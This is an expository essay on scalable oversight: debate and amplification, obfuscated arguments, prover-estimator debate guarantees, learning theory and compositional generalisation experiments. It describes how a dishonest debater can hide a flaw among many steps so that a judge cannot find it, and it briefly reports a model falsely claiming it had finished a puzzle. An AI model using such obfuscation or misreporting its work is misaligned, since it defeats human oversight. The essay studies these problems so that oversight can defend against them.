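An argument can be unreliable in much the same way without anyone having planned it. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

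0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The argument is more likely than not to contain an error, but a judge who asks about any one step should be almost certain that the step is sound. A judge who examined 20 random steps would find no errors 98% of the time.

A good argument can look just like this to the judge. The honest debater presents 1,000 true steps, and the dishonest opponent says there is probably a mistake somewhere but it is hard to say where. An honest opponent says the same thing about an obfuscated argument. A judge who always sides with whoever presents the argument will accept obfuscated arguments, and one who always sides with the doubter will reject long honest arguments.

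Asking the judge to be more certain about each step doesn't help much. To be 90% confident in a chain of 1,000 independent steps, the judge would need to be about 99.99% confident in each one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics problems and found that the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single statement to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

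The researchers had hoped that debaters could show an enormous tree was trustworthy by exploring small parts of it. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because it is short enough or because it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions have no argument of either kind. They also thought the problem could limit amplification, because a decomposition may contain sub-questions that the model cannot answer, and people cannot always distinguish such a decomposition from a good one without expanding the tree.

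### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

Let each claim split into q subclaims, with d levels of splitting. The debate begins as follows:

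1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
3. The system draws a yes or no at random, using Bob's probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.

The debaters then repeat these moves at each level:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims whose answers determine whether it is true.
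3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. He might say, for instance, that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. The system draws a set of true and false values from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. The result counts as 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. Alice's reward depends on the gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If she said "too low", she gains when the result is higher than his probability and loses when it is lower. If she said "too high", it is the other way round, and if she said "about right" she gets nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
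6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim at the next level.

At the bottom of the tree, a human judgement replaces the random draw. Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and her reward is the gap between his probability and the human judgement.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument in which each claim rests on ten subclaims, three levels deep, so that there are 1,000 statements at the bottom and exactly one is false. Under the older rules, Bob would have to choose a branch three times, and he would find the false statement in one debate out of 1,000. Under the new rules, he gives the main claim a probability of zero and each of its ten subclaims 90%, because one of them is false and each is equally likely to be the one. Alice picks a subclaim, and Bob gives each statement below it 99%. She picks again, and he gives each statement at the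 bottom 99.9%. If Alice then says "too low", she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average reward is zero.

This works even if Bob does not know the truth, as long as his probabilities are good enough that Alice cannot predict whether they are too high or too low.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. Suppose that each subclaim, taken by itself, has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong. A split is ρ-stable if the combined answer then has at most a probability ρ × ε of coming out wrong, however the errors are related. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the version of July 2026.)

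A majority of independent findings can be quite stable. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the majority changes is at most 4%. If the conclusion needed all of 99 studies to be right, the same error rate could give it a 99% chance of failing.

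The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts. The first guarantees an honest prover a minimum average reward. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. Bob may give false probabilities for several rounds, but at some level he has to give correct ones or face the human verdict, and Alice earns a reward for the gap. The protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ at each level so that this gain outweighs her earlier losses.

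The second part limits what Alice can gain by lying. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below 1/ρ^(d+1) times her share of correct answers, plus a small margin η. If she always lies, her average payoff is at most η. This part does not require stability. Together, the two parts mean that if Alice settles on a strategy and Bob plays the best response to it, she gets the highest payoff by answering nearly all questions correctly.

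Bob's computation has to stay within a bounded multiple of Alice's, but the bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The obfuscated example above used ten, and Bob could manage only because the right probabilities were obvious. In general the protocol needs splits with few subclaims, so it gives up the wide, shallow trees that Irving counted among debate's advantages.

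### When stability fails

Suppose the tree still has ten branches and three levels, but all 1,000 statements at the bottom are true. Alice is honest, and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob lies by giving the same probabilities he gave when Alice was obfuscating: zero for the main claim, 90% for the first subclaims, 99% for the next ones and 99.9% for the last. These are consistent from level to level, so Alice gains nothing before the bottom level. There she is right that 99.9% is too low, and she earns 0.001.

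That is about a quarter of the 1/256 that an honest prover could count on with ρ = 4. It is more than the zero she averaged with the false argument, but in a single debate the two cases look almost the same, because only a large loss about once in 1,000 debates separates them. An honest prover with an unstable argument will therefore usually fail to earn the protocol's reward for honesty, even if both debaters know she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject some true arguments than accept false ones.

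Setting ρ to 10 would satisfy the condition, because a split into q parts never needs a ρ above q. But the guaranteed payoff would then fall to 1/10,000, and it would keep shrinking as fast as the tree grew. With a smaller ρ, training on a tree with d levels needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 64 debates, compared with 1,000 if Bob picks branches at random under the older rules.

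Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. In one example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, she has written a large piece of software and supplies so many tests that Bob can doubt any one of them and still think the code probably works. A long mathematical proof doesn't have this stability, because a single false step breaks it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to give proofs in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

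Even with stable arguments, the theorem does not show that training will find the right debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists by describing how to construct him, but they point out that nobody can carry out the construction, because each step requires the true answers. The guarantee also holds only on average over the question distribution, so an honest answer can lose on a particular question.

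For Alice, the theorem assumes that, on all but a small share of the top-level questions, the model can answer every subclaim in the decomposition. The tree with ten branches and three levels has 1,111 nodes. If a model gets each node right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole tree right only about a third of the time.

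## When can a small sample reveal a rule for exponentially many questions?

Amplification and debate need models that answer correctly at nodes outside their training data. This is possible only if those nodes are connected in some way to the training nodes. The simplest connection is a single rule that produces every answer in the tree. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, gives the number of examples sufficient to find such a rule.

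### Seventy thousand examples

Suppose the correct rule belongs to a finite set H of candidates, fixed before anyone looks at the data. The learner sees randomly drawn questions with their correct answers, and picks any candidate that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it picks will have an error rate of at most ε, provided that the number of examples is at least

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

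where |H| is the number of candidates. The error rate here is the average-case error.

The proof bounds the chance that any bad candidate, meaning one with an error rate above ε, fits all n examples. A bad candidate answers a random question correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

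If the rule has a description of 1,000 bits, there are 2^1000 candidates, and ln|H| is about 693. With ε and δ both at 1%, the learner needs

(693.1 + 4.6) / 0.01 ≈ 70,000 examples.

The formula does not include the size of the tree, so the answer is the same for 3.5 billion leaves as for 2^100. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) states the bound with an extra factor of two, which would make it 140,000.

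Raising the confidence by reducing δ from 1% to one in a million adds only about 900 examples. Lengthening the rule can add much more, because the number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the description. A thousand bits is about 125 characters, or one sentence. If it took a book of a million characters to describe how an expert judges questions, the formula would give about 550 million examples. This is an upper limit, so a learner may need fewer.

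The formula's guarantee allows some nodes to be wrong. At an error rate of 1%, up to 35 million of 3.5 billion leaves could be wrong. To guarantee fewer than one wrong leaf, ε would have to be below one in 3.5 billion, and the formula would then require 2.4 trillion examples. That is about 700 examples per leaf, which is more work than checking every leaf. The errors may also be concentrated, because the learner's rule can be wrong on an entire branch if that branch supplies less than 1% of the training questions.

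The guarantee also depends on three assumptions. The examples must be independent random draws from the distribution on which the rule will be used, so training on five-level trees gives no guarantee for 20-level ones. The correct rule must be among the candidates, and the training answers must agree with it. If the human judges make mistakes, the answers may not fit any candidate. Finally, the guarantee assumes the learner has unlimited time to search the candidates, and this example has about 10^301 of them.

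### Two trees that a sample cannot reveal

If a coin toss decided the yes-or-no answer at each of the 3.5 billion leaves, a learner that had seen 70,000 leaves would know 0.002% of the tree and could only guess at the rest. To get 99% of the leaves right, it would have to see 98% of them and guess the other 2%. There would be 2^3,486,784,401 candidate rules, one for each way of filling in the leaves, so the formula would still hold but would require more examples than there are leaves.

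Real trees contain facts of this kind, such as the date of the last repair at each bus stop in a city. Training on some stops won't reveal the dates for the others. But a model that can look up the records when it answers only has to learn how to find the dates and use them. Similarly, the permutations in the 2018 permutation task were arbitrary, but each question included its permutation.

Even a short rule may be impossible to learn in practice. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), described a tree in which one short secret determines every leaf. A publicly known procedure, G, stretches a random string into one twice as long, for example from 128 bits to 256. A secret 128-bit string, the seed, goes at the top of the tree. G expands it to 256 bits, and the first half goes to the left branch and the second half to the right. Repeating this at every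 node for 128 levels produces 2^128 leaves, about 3.4 × 10^38, each with its own string. The first bit of that string can serve as the leaf's yes-or-no answer. Anyone who knows the seed can compute any leaf with 128 applications of G, one for each level of the path down to it.

Only the seed is unknown, so there are 2^128 candidate rules. By the formula, about 9,300 examples are enough for an error rate of 1%. Those examples contain enough information, but the learner still has to find a seed that fits them. Trying every seed at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

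Goldreich and his co-authors proved that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the leaves from coin tosses, even if it chooses which leaves to see. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. A polynomial-time learner that predicted unseen leaves noticeably better than chance could tell them from coin tosses, so choosing the training questions more cleverly does not help.

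Alan Turing described this idea before anyone proved it. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) quotes him on a small program he had put on a computer in Manchester. It used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another. Turing defied anyone to predict its reply to a number they had not tried.

Ordinary question trees, such as one about public transport, may be much easier to learn than this one because nobody designs them to be unpredictable. But a supervisor can't conclude that a tree is learnable just because a short rule generates it.

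### Showing the steps

The secret tree becomes easy to learn if each training example shows the strings at every node on the path from the top to a leaf, as well as the answer. The first example then contains the seed, from which the learner can compute the whole tree. If the examples leave out the top string and start one level down, the learner needs two of them, one from each half of the tree. This works because each string determines everything below it. In the coin-toss tree, no intermediate value connects one leaf with another, so showing the path would not help.

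The learner could use those strings because it already knew G. If it must also learn the procedure, it needs to see smaller steps. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) analysed this case for every yes-or-no function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Any such function has a circuit of simple logic gates, each with a few inputs. Each training example includes the output of every gate, between the question and the final answer.

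Wies and his co-authors prove that, with the gate outputs, a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can learn the function to any desired accuracy in a polynomial number of training steps. Without the gate outputs, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some of these functions on which every polynomial-time learner's error rate stays close to 50%. This second result relies on earlier work, including that of Goldreich and colleagues.

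The positive result requires each step to depend on only a few earlier values. The bound on the amount of training grows exponentially with the number of these values, so a step that depends on half of a long question is hard to learn, unlike a gate with two inputs. Halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the bound.

During training the network sees the correct results of earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on its own results, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the final answer's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, each measured with correct earlier results, even if the errors are related. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each has an error rate of 0.001%, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

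They also ran an experiment on parity. The input is a string of bits, half of which belong to a hidden set, and the task is to say whether the number of 1s in that set is odd or even. For 32 bits there are about 600 million possible sets, so by the formula only about 2,500 examples are needed. Yet a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, had not learned the task after more than two million training steps. It learned easily once the training examples also included the parity of pairs of hidden bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the whole set.

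Ordinary algebra can find parity's hidden set quickly, because each example gives a linear equation and the equations can be solved together. The experiment shows that the usual way of training a network can fail even on a problem with a short rule and plenty of data, and that intermediate answers can fix this.

Wies and his co-authors require a correct label for every step, and the number of steps must be polynomial in the length of the question. Nobody could label every step of a full three-way tree with 20 levels, which has 5.2 billion nodes. The paper leaves open whether a small number of labels could give a similar advantage.

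### One rule for every step

Joshi and his co-authors study what happens when the same rule applies at every step. In their model, a function takes a string and outputs the next token, which is a word or symbol. The string with that token added to the end becomes the function's next input. After T steps, the last token is the answer. Language models generate text this way, using the same weights for each token.

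The learner's choice of function determines the whole chain, so there are no more possible chains than functions. Learning a 1,000-bit function therefore takes about 70,000 examples whether it runs for ten steps or a billion, even if the learner sees only the final answers. If each of 1,000 steps could follow a different 1,000-bit rule, the description would grow to a million bits and the formula would give 69 million examples.

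Many classes contain infinitely many rules, for instance because the rules have adjustable numbers. Theorists then usually replace ln|H| with the VC dimension, d, the largest number of questions for which the class has a rule matching every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for such classes, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to d × T if the examples show only the final answer, while about d × log T are enough if they show the whole chain.

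*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) later removed even the logarithm, proving that the number of examples need not depend on T when the chains are visible. When only the final answers are visible, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the class of rules.

A fairly simple method gets the best possible growth rate when there are two kinds of token. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, train several predictors on random resamples of the data and choose each token by majority vote. For a 1% chance of failure, their theorem uses 18 predictors for chains of 1,000 tokens and 28 for chains of a million. They count a chain as correct only if every token is right. The vote can achieve this even if every predictor makes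 mistakes, as long as most predictors are right at each step.

Visible chains also reduce the computation needed for learning. A chain of T tokens contains T examples of the same step, so if a single step is easy to learn, the chain is too. Joshi and his co-authors prove that a polynomial-time method can learn from visible chains when each step is a simple weighted vote over the most recent bits. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of learning circuits, they show that no polynomial-time method can learn even this simple function from the final answers alone.

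Their most general result concerns Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The program is a table that tells the machine what to do for each combination of its internal state and the symbol it is reading. A machine with 20 states and three symbols has 60 entries in its table and 120^60 possible tables. The formula gives about 29,000 examples, however long the program runs.

But the examples get longer. If the program runs for a billion steps, each example has to show a billion tokens. Working through the whole 20-level question tree as one chain would create the same problem. Amplification avoids it by training on one node and its direct sub-questions at a time.

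The learner can learn the 60-entry table by filling in each entry when it sees the machine use it. After it has seen all 60, it knows the program exactly and can run it for any number of steps. If one entry never comes up, the learner fills it in arbitrarily. This may hardly matter on questions like those in training. But almost every longer calculation could use the missing entry, so a learner with an error rate below 1% in training could fail on nearly all the longer problems. Joshi and colleagues prove their theorems for chains of one fixed length, on questions from the training distribution, and leave longer chains to future work.

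### When the steps are hidden but leave traces

A network can sometimes discover intermediate steps that nobody has shown it. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues tested this in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), using artificial data they call the random hierarchy model. A label at the top generates a group of features, each feature generates a group of smaller features, and so on, roughly as a face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, which consist of edges. Each label or feature can generate any of m interchangeable groups. The network sees only the symbols at the bottom and has to name the label at the top.

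Take eight labels, three levels, groups of two features and m = 8. There are eight symbols at the bottom, and about 16.8 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and his co-authors found that networks with more layers than the data had levels needed about

(number of labels) × m^(number of levels)

examples, which is about 4,100 here. Two-layer networks needed a number proportional to all the possible inputs.

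The deep networks could do this because some groups at the bottom were more common under some labels than others. With enough examples, these correlations stand out from chance, and the network can learn which groups are interchangeable. It can then treat each set of interchangeable groups as one symbol, which removes a level from the problem. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the deeper layers stopped responding to swaps between equivalent groups at about the number of examples the network needed to learn the task. Their evidence for the growth rate comes mainly from experiments, and they proved the link with correlations only for a simplified network.

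Parity lacks these traces because, when the input bits are random, any group that omits even one hidden bit has no correlation with the answer. A network therefore can't find the right groups one level at a time.

The random hierarchy results are also less encouraging for very deep trees than for shallow ones. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of symbols at the bottom, but exponentially with the number of levels. With m = 8 and 20 levels, the network needs about 10^18 examples per label, and each example includes every symbol at the bottom of a tree. For trees that deep, the network would have to see some of the intermediate steps, or the rules would have to repeat from level to level in a way it could exploit.

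### Learning to play a very large game

In debate, a learner also has to find good moves against an opponent, from a set too large to list. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem using regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over many rounds by using the best single move every time. When both players in a game with one winner and one loser keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

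If a statement is 1,000 bits long, there are N = 2^1000 possible moves, so a player cannot keep a score for each one. Chen and colleagues assume instead that the player has a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the move that would have done best against them. Even if the oracle always returns the exact best move, an efficient player's worst-case regret is still of order √N, about 3 × 10^150, which gives no useful guarantee for any number of rounds that anyone could play.

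Adding random noise to the score of every move before the oracle picks the best one makes the player harder to exploit. With a method that Kalai and Vempala published in 2005, the total regret after R rounds is then at most of order

√(R × ln N).

Ignoring the constant, about seven million rounds are enough to bring the average regret per round down to 1% of the maximum reward. As with the 1,000-bit rule, the number of rounds depends on the logarithm, which is again about 693. Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also achieves the same rate for a second measure of regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time it came up. They note that the simpler measure is enough for debates with one winner and one loser.

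The theorem leaves the hard part of debate to the oracle and counts each search through 2^1000 statements as one unit of time. A debater facing an obfuscated argument about factoring would need an oracle that could find the factors.

If a debate has several turns, the formula also has to count complete plans for replying, not just single statements. Suppose there are 1,000 possible statements at every turn and each debater speaks twice. The second speaker's plan has to include a reply to each of 1,000 openings, and then to each of a million combinations of the opponent's two statements. The logarithm of the number of plans is about seven million, compared with about seven for a single choice among 1,000 statements. This logarithm grows with the number of positions in the tree, so the saving from using it largely disappears. The guarantee also applies only to repeated rounds of the same game,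 not to debates that each have a new question.

Chen and colleagues tried out noise in a small debate experiment. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Only the debaters could see the passage. One defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. The researchers added noise to the judge's feedback, had the debaters choose their words with some randomness, or did both.

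The judge picked the correct answer more often with both than with neither (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because a two-tailed test would give about 0.09 and the researchers compared three noisy versions with the original. The models also did not train on the debates, so the experiment does not test whether repeated play leads to an equilibrium.

Reaching an equilibrium matters because most guarantees about debate apply only there. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) says that UK AISI's alignment team wants a proof that debaters are honest at equilibrium and, separately, empirical evidence that training has reached one. He adds that standard proofs of efficient convergence usually do not cover the models people use today.

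### What a learnable tree needs

A small sample can be enough only if the same short rule applies at a great many nodes. When the model answers, it also needs access to any facts that don't follow from the rule. Each step should be simple enough to learn separately, and the training examples should either show the steps or contain correlations from which a network can learn them. Training also has to cover every kind of step, including those that matter only in deep trees.

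Human reasoning has some of these properties. HCH uses the same rule everywhere because Hannah answers every question in the tree. People also seem to reuse a modest number of methods across subjects, such as comparing costs, looking for counterexamples and checking whether a source is reliable. Cagnetta and his co-authors argue that tasks which networks learn from realistic amounts of data must be highly structured, since an arbitrary task with so many inputs would require far more data. The success of language models on ordinary questions therefore suggests that much human reasoning has learnable structure. That success is weaker evidence about the hard questions for which people would need amplification or debate.

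A rule that captured all of Hannah's knowledge would be enormously long, but a language model already has much of that knowledge before training on decompositions begins. The new examples only have to supply the missing part, so the rule's length is less of a problem, though nobody knows how long the missing part is. Hannah's judgements are also not perfectly consistent, so the assumption that some candidate rule fits every answer is unlikely to hold exactly.

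The size of each step is a more serious concern. When Hannah combines three answers about a transit system, she may draw on hundreds of things she knows about cities, budgets and passengers, far more than the two inputs of a simple logic gate. She could split her reasoning into smaller steps, but some expert judgement may be hard to split, and some questions contain a calculation as hard as factoring.

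In amplification, the results on visible steps apply fairly directly to the human predictor, which is trained on H's sub-questions. They do not apply to X, which is trained only on questions and final answers.

It is hardest to be confident that a sample contains every kind of step. Suppose only one node in 100,000 needs a certain kind of reasoning. A random sample of 70,000 nodes would miss all such nodes about half the time, but a tree with 5.2 billion nodes would have about 52,000 of them.

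## Do trained models cope with deeper trees and new combinations?

The learning theorems for visible steps cover chains of one fixed length, and the 2018 amplification experiment did not test problems larger than those in training. Only experiments can show whether real models can handle longer chains or larger problems.

Suppose a model has learned from sums of up to ten digits and then adds two 100-digit numbers correctly. It may have learned the rule for one step, adding a column and carrying, and applied it 100 times. It may have seen 100-digit sums elsewhere in its training data. Or it may have explicitly decomposed the sum at test time, handing each column to a copy of itself, so that no single call had to handle a long sum.

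These explanations have very different consequences for a question tree. Distillation requires X to answer deep questions in a single call, so X needs a rule that holds at every depth. Similar problems in the training data don't help in parts of the tree where nobody has data. Explicit decomposition works only as far down as the system's resources allow.

### Early failures, and whether scale cures them

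Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) introduced SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a sequence of actions. Networks did well on random new commands but badly when a command needed a longer sequence than any in training, or put a newly learned verb into a familiar construction. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) found similar limits in language models on tasks such as long multiplication. It argued that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of carrying out the procedure.

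*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Qiu and colleagues tested whether larger models handle new combinations better. The task was to turn sentences into formal representations of their meaning. When models were trained further on the task, larger ones generally did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. Models that were only given examples in the prompt did improve with size, but smaller models with extra training still outperformed them.

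More data of the same kind may not help much either. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested image-recognition models on combinations of features that were absent from training, and accuracy fell by between 27% and 95%. Adding more images of the combinations already in the training set did not fix this. Adding more classes did help, even when the total number of images stayed the same. If this carries over to question trees, a few hundred questions about unfamiliar subjects would help more than another thousand about bus routes, though recognising images is very different from splitting questions.

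Models have become far more capable since those studies, but increasing their size has not eliminated the problem. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, which cites studies from as late as 2026, still calls language models unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, though it acknowledges that they can do some superhuman tasks.

### Learning to split and learning to answer

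Amplification trains the human predictor to split questions and X to answer them. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared how well a small open model, Vicuna-13B, can learn each skill from a large one, GPT-3.5. The splitter listed up to three sub-questions, and the solver then answered them and the original question.

With GPT-3.5 as both splitter and solver, the system scored 65.1 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and 55.7 on DROP, a set of questions about short passages. Replacing the splitter with a small model trained on GPT-3.5's splits hardly changed the scores, which were 67.0 and 55.2. Replacing the solver with a small model trained on GPT-3.5's answers lowered the scores to 49.0 and 13.4.

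Wu and colleagues then tested each small model on the subject it had not trained on. A splitter trained on the reading questions scored 63.2 on mathematics, and one trained on mathematics scored 51.1 on reading. The corresponding solvers scored only 11.3 and 8.0. They concluded that splitting generalises well across subjects and solving does not.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 makes the transfer look better than it was. Vicuna could split questions in a new subject mostly because it could already do so quite well before training. Untrained, it scored 62.9 as a splitter on mathematics and 47.1 on reading. Training on reading questions added 0.2 points on mathematics, while training on mathematics itself added 4.9. In the other direction, training on mathematics added 3.9 points on reading, compared with 10.8 from training on reading.

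The experiment also went only one level down, so it doesn't show how trained models cope with deeper trees. One result supports amplification's use of two separate models. When Wu and colleagues used the trained splitter as a solver, it scored 6.0 on mathematics, compared with 28.4 for the untrained model.

### From 16 digits to 100

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) ran the recent experiment most like amplification, reported in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They trained a small transformer (14 million parameters) on labelled problems up to a certain size. The model then answered slightly larger problems, and they added its answers to the training data as if they were correct. They retrained it and repeated the process without supplying any more labels.

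| Task | Labelled problems | Size reached | Filter on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 1 to 16 digits | 100 digits, almost perfect | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1 to 10 characters | Over 120 characters, perfect | None |
| Addition, first digit first | 1 to 10 digits | 70 digits, above 98% | Drop answers that are too short |
| Multiplication, with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits, almost perfect | Drop short answers and require 4 of 5 models to agree |
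| Shortest path in a maze | Up to 9 moves | 30 moves | Require all 3 models to agree |

Standard transformers had struggled with copying and long addition for years. Lee and colleagues removed these failures by changing the training, without altering the architecture. For several of the tasks, starting from a pretrained language model made progress faster.

The model went from 16 digits to 100 one digit at a time, over 84 rounds, and by the end it had trained on sums of nearly every length in between. The 100-digit result therefore shows that a model can supply its own training data for longer sums, as long as each round goes only a small step beyond what it can already do. It doesn't show that a rule learned on short sums holds at any length. In a question tree, the longer sums would correspond to nodes that no person had judged but that training had still reached.

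In amplification, H splits each harder question into easier ones. Lee and colleagues had no splitting procedure, so their model had to solve slightly harder problems unaided, which made the size of each step important. In multiplication, going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 digits gave poor results, so they lengthened one number at a time.

Without filters, the models failed on the harder tasks. Accuracy on addition with the leading digit first collapsed within ten rounds, and accuracy on 6 × 6-digit multiplication reached only 13.7% after seven. Errors in one round became training data for the next, and a newly trained model was usually less accurate on the next length than the answers it had learned from. Most wrong answers in multiplication were too short because the model had skipped steps, so checking length helped. Requiring four of five separately trained models to agree raised the accuracy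 of the new training answers for 5 × 6-digit multiplication from 31% to 93.3%.

These filters need no answer key, but they suit arithmetic better than most subjects. Longer sums have longer answers, so length can help reveal a wrong one, but a bad argument about public transport can be as long as a good one. Checking whether models agree also won't catch an error they all make. For an open-ended question, it's hard to say what the next size up would be.

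### Does reinforcement learning teach combination?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results instead of giving it solutions to imitate. Researchers disagree about whether this can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reported that it can, if the model already has the individual skills.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports results in tension with that finding. The problems were calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Some were chains, in which the model had to solve several calculations in order and use each result in the next. Two models first learned from worked examples of single calculations, and one also saw worked examples of chains of two. Both then did reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. The model that had seen chains of two learned to solve the longer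 ones. The other did not improve at all, although it could do each calculation separately.

*OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. Its training rewarded models for each of two skills separately and left out every problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but they almost always failed when a problem required both. They combined the skills successfully only when the two were conceptually close and the joint training had reinforced both enough.

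A possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes does. If a model never feeds one result into the next calculation, there is nothing to reinforce, and a few examples of chains of two may be enough to get it started. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty for models given examples in the prompt, which had to recognise that a task was a combination and match each skill to the right step.

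This is mildly good news for amplification, which shows the model how a person combines answers instead of leaving it to discover how. But *Select and Improve* trained its model on chains of three to five calculations, rewarding correct answers at those lengths, and reports gains on chains of that kind. It does not show generalisation to greater depth.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that reasoning models fail at depth. It tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, using puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move eight discs, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the seven onto it. Each seven-disc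 move splits in the same way, so the puzzle is a question tree with two branches at each node, and n discs need at least 2^n − 1 moves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs and essentially none with nine. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

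Critics replied that the test measured how much a model could write. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, and the models had at most 64,000 tokens. In preliminary tests, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that would print the 15-disc solution. Their accuracy was very high, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the collapse begins at roughly 100 to 200 moves, well within the limit. An eight-disc puzzle takes 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came at around move 40. They also dropped puzzles of more than 12 discs to address the concern about length.

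A second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, this is impossible for six or more pairs. The revised version leaves those cases out. Shojaee and colleagues say this does not affect their main finding, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

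The share of puzzles a model solves completely can fall suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish the 31-move, five-disc puzzle in 73% of attempts, but a 255-move puzzle in only 8%. But a constant error rate does not fit these results very well. If the first mistake comes around move 40 on average, the error rate is about 2.5% per move, and the model would solve the five-disc puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, so it does not seem to have applied one rule equally reliably at every size.

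*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a solution failing. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to move seven discs in 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct and the 23rd was illegal, but it continued and stopped at move 63 with a statement that it had finished. Sixty-three is the right number for six discs, though one run can't show why the model stopped there.

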